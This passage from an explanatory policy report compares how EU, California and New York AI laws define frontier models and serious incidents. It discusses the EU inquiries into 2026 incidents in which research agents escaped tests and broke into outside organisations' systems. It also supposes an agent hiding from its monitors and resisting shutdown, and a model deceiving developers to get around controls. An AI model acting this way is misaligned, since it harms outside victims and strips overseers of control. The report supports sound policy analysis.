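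The damage in most of these cases was mild, and people could stop the agents and fix the problem, which supports planning for recoverable harm. The incidents also show how a larger accident could happen, since the targets were outsiders who had not agreed to take part in any test. But they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the hacking tests ran without the usual safeguards. The British case is stronger evidence of bad judgement by the models than Anthropic's four, because Anthropic's agents had been told by mistake that they could not reach the internet.

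### What tests can miss

Tests before release should give earlier warning than accidents do, but outside testers work under tight limits. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days to evaluate it, under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR assessed whether the model would greatly speed up AI research and did not try to judge whether the model's aims were safe. A legislator could easily mistake such an evaluation for a general certificate of safety.

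Small tests also miss rare failures. If all 43 of AISI's runs with Mythos 5 had gone well, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. An agent that people run millions of times could do a lot of damage even if it failed far less often than that. Test results are even weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested.

Tests are more useful as warnings when they reveal a specific problem that someone can prepare for. In an earlier CRUX experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable instance of human help. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) advises app stores to prepare for large numbers of spam submissions. The harm is mild, but the warning is specific about who should act and what to expect.

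### Observations that would favour each position

The case for waiting would be stronger if new models kept failing at open-ended research through 2027 and 2028, and if accidents with agents remained rare and easy to repair. But a year without news of accidents would be good evidence that they are rare only if companies reported them reliably. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious incident happened this year. If the public would hear about 90% of such incidents, a year without news lowers that chance to about 9%. If the public would hear about only 20%, the chance falls to about 44%. Supporters of waiting therefore have a strong reason to want mandatory incident reports.

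Rules for the middle scenario would look best if agents in ordinary use began to cause real but repairable losses, and if outside testers found serious faults in time for developers to fix them. The British incident partly fits this pattern, since testers noticed the behaviour within days and AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests. The rules would look too weak if failures grew more severe even as developers kept fixing faults.

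People planning for the worst case should watch the open-ended tests most closely. If agents began producing research that the original authors would accept, a major obstacle to recursive self-improvement would be gone. A sharp acceleration in TasteVal's final scores would also suggest that this obstacle was weakening. It would be more alarming still if an agent deliberately hid from its monitors and kept running after its developer tried to stop it, though by then a government might have little time to impose strict rules.

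Preparation makes most sense while the measurements conflict, as they do now. It also depends on officials hearing about danger quickly and acting on it, so the most useful figure to track is the time between an incident and an official response. A government body ran the test in the British case and noticed the problem within days, but in Anthropic's January case the evidence stayed in a company's files for months, and no government could have responded to it.

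## Whether laws can follow capabilities as they change

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious failures to officials. Legislators had to define which models or companies these laws cover and which failures count as serious, and they wrote the main definitions in all three before the incidents of summer 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
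|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Follows California |
| Harm | "Systemic risk": large-scale damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Follows California |
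| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature |
| Position in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

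### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since such abilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that the model is not risky, as WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

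This definition changes with the technology, because the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact. If progress stalls, the leading models will still count as high-impact even if they turn out to be harmless. If progress is fast, a model that can break into banks may soon no longer be among the most advanced, though it will be just as able to do so. The Commission can keep such a model under the rules through the clause about equivalent impact, but only if officials decide to use it.

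The threshold has barely changed. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official text as of 27 July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, a secondary law that the Commission drafts and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission made a review one of its priorities for the year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

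By April, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission still had not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The July text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". The Commission could have changed the threshold quickly but has left it alone for at least a year after governments asked for a change.

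Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶ operations would not solve the problem for long. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2010 to 2024, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into specific commitments. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They set their own limits for acceptable risk and agree to continue developing or using a model only if its risks stay within those limits. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

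The Code is easier to revise than the Act, but the Act has also changed twice to follow the technology. The first change was the late addition of rules for general-purpose models. Uuk, in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, regards this as a success for adaptive lawmaking, although he thinks only enforcement will show whether it was enough. The second change, a package of amendments in July 2026, banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and moved the deadlines for high-risk uses to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards arrived late and made compliance more burdensome than expected.

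Frequent revision gives companies a less stable set of rules to plan around. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as for the original training run. This partly accounts for models like o1, but the law does not count the computing power a model uses to answer questions.

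The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and its cause, which must be a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

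Some alarming AI accidents do not have to be reported in California. Loss of control counts as a reportable critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An incident in which agents broke into a company's computers but hurt nobody might meet neither condition.

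The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It can't change them itself, so each update needs a new bill.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, was stricter than California's law. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have covered some models trained on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban on risky releases and adopted most of California's definitions. The amended law gives companies less time to report incidents than California's does and creates an office in the Department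 of Financial Services to oversee the companies. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both states define harm at the level of a middle scenario, since society could recover from an incident that killed 50 people or cost $1 billion. But the duties they impose on companies are closer to what a mild scenario would require. Companies must disclose a great deal, yet neither law gives officials a general power to stop a dangerous model. The EU's rules are closer to what intermediate risk requires, because the Commission can inspect a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). All three laws mention loss of control, but none requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before building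 it.

### Federal law in the US

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law imposing general safety duties on frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

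Congress has not overridden the states' laws either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies have to follow SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

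### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but it could not have lowered the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

In 2024 the bill's compute and cost thresholds were close together. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price per operation halves, the same training costs about $69 million and the bill no longer applies. Ordinary improvements in chips would therefore have shrunk the bill's coverage, even without better training methods.

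Governor Gavin Newsom warned in his veto message that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which matched leading American models on many benchmarks. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Critics of the bill have cited this as proof that its $100 million threshold was obsolete almost immediately.

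V3 was also below both compute thresholds. A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter for each unit of training text. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion units of text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the Californian threshold and a third of the European one.

DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that its figure is incomplete. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the price of buying the chips. Including these costs would not have changed whether SB 1047 covered the model, because the bill counted only the computing power used to train it. They matter much more under the rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, which is based on a company's whole research budget. A company that spends $5.6 million on one training run may spend many times more on the work that makes the run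 possible.

V3's low training cost also does not show that SB 1047 would have missed a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The bill was aimed at models more powerful than those on sale in 2024, and V3 matched models that probably also used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek avoided some development costs that OpenAI had already paid.

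A cost threshold can still be useful if expensive models acquire dangerous abilities first and cheap ones copy them later. At the rate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Officials would have roughly that long to prepare for cheaper copies, or less if distillation speeds up the process. DeepSeek is strong evidence against relying on a fixed cost threshold for many years, but it does little to undermine using one to find the first dangerous model.

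### How five designs fail

| Design | If progress is faster than expected | If progress is slower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Better methods produce dangerous models below the line | Cheaper chips push many harmless models above it |
| Capability or risk threshold | New dangers appear that nobody has a test for | Few models reach it, but developers still pay for testing |
| Rules on companies | A small or new company builds a dangerous model before it meets the size test | Large companies keep paying to comply although their models do little harm |
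| Definition updated by an agency | The update comes too late | The agency keeps or widens rules that nobody needs |
| Broad duty that leaves the method to the company | The company decides what is enough, and officials may disagree only after an accident | Cautious companies overspend, and others produce empty paperwork |

Developers can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test its abilities. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models officials should examine, but a poor way to decide which are dangerous. Cheaper chips can push harmless models above the threshold while better methods let dangerous ones stay below it, and these advances usually arrive together. A regulator who raises the threshold to exclude harmless models also excludes more of the efficient dangerous ones.

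A capability threshold follows the danger more closely. It also adjusts well to slow progress, because strict duties never begin if models never acquire the capability. Its weakness is measurement. The EU's Code lets each company choose its own tests and levels of acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different conclusions about similar models.

Rules on companies still work well when methods change, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, but the size test determines which companies face which duties. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by one of OpenAI's founders, raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. Under SB 53's revenue test, such a company would have only the lighter duties, even if it trained the world's most capable model. A test based on research spending would probably cover it, but neither test would cover a small team like the one behind Vicuna.

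SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to large companies with large models. This protects small firms, but it also means a developer that falls below either threshold escapes those duties. Applying them to developers that meet either threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but burden more harmless ones. A legislator who expects mild harms would therefore do better to require both thresholds, while one who fears extreme harms would do better to require only one.

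Letting an agency update the definition, as the EU formally does, should make updates faster, but lobbying can still delay them. A change to the threshold decides which companies have to comply, so governments and industry lobby over it as they would over a law. Legislators could reduce the damage from delay by setting a deadline for each review and stating what happens if the agency misses it. For example, an automatic fourfold increase in the threshold every year would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, but would gradually exempt older models that might still be dangerous.

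A broad duty requires the least foresight from legislators. A company that must take reasonable care to avoid serious harm has to consider agents escaping onto the internet even if no legislator imagined it. But companies learn exactly what the duty requires only when a regulator or court rules on a case, possibly years later. Broad duties therefore adapt best in the middle scenario, where incidents are frequent enough to learn from and mild enough to recover from.

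### The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's response to the summer's escapes is the first serious test of these rules. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked outside organisations. Both companies gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to the Euronews report *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

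On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company has yet been found to have broken the law.

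The companies' best defence is that the incidents happened during research. The AI Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments left both exemptions in place.

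The second exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents reached real companies, but OpenAI did not intend them to attack Hugging Face, so an accidental escape fits this definition badly and the exemption may still apply.

It also matters which model was responsible. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's technical report found an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares (2026) that the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as placing something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

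The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. The text gives this some support, because developers must reduce systemic risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The Commission also thinks a company can place a model on the market without selling it. Under its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

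*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the most detailed study of this problem. It concludes that the Act probably covers models that companies use only in-house. It reads the scientific exemption narrowly and supports this reading with a comparison to EU chemicals law, which also treats scientific research differently from research aimed at products. Under that law, scientific research must take place under controlled conditions and involve less than one tonne of a substance a year. By that standard, an experiment whose agents broke into other companies' computers would hardly count as controlled, although a court would not have to use a definition from chemicals law.

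But even Pistillo's reading may not cover the summer's incidents. He thinks the Act does not apply to research and testing before a company starts using a model internally, so OpenAI's research model could be exempt if it was still being tested. The Act might also not apply because putting a system into service for one's own use means using it in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in the US. The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, but a European victim would not by itself show that the companies had used the system there.

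The Commission may have a better case if it focuses on the models both companies already sell in Europe, because the Act clearly applies to those. Both companies also signed the Code, which commits them to assessing risks throughout a model's life. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but it would still have to connect them to a model the law covers.

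A duty to report is easier to check, but the same dispute affects it. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. But the report was required only if the Act covers incidents in testing.

Regulators who won the argument about scope would still have a problem with remedies. Withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned in Soares's article that a company can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the fault. This would fit the danger much better than a ban on sales, and the Commission could probably justify it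 as a way of reducing risk, if the Act applies at all.

So far the Act's broad duties have held up better than its definitions. A duty to reduce the risk of losing control fits the summer's failures well, although the drafters had not seen anything like them. It is unclear whether the Act applies to those failures, because the drafters wrote its scope for products. California's SB 53 has the opposite problem. It expressly covers internal use, but its threshold for harm is so high that the same failures may not count.

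The Commission cannot close the European gap with a delegated act, because it can use one to update the Act's thresholds and benchmarks but not its scope. It would have to propose another amendment to the European Parliament and the member states. The July 2026 amendments took about eight months to go from proposal to law, with strong political support for finishing before existing deadlines. At that speed, an amendment proposed in January 2027 would become law around September.
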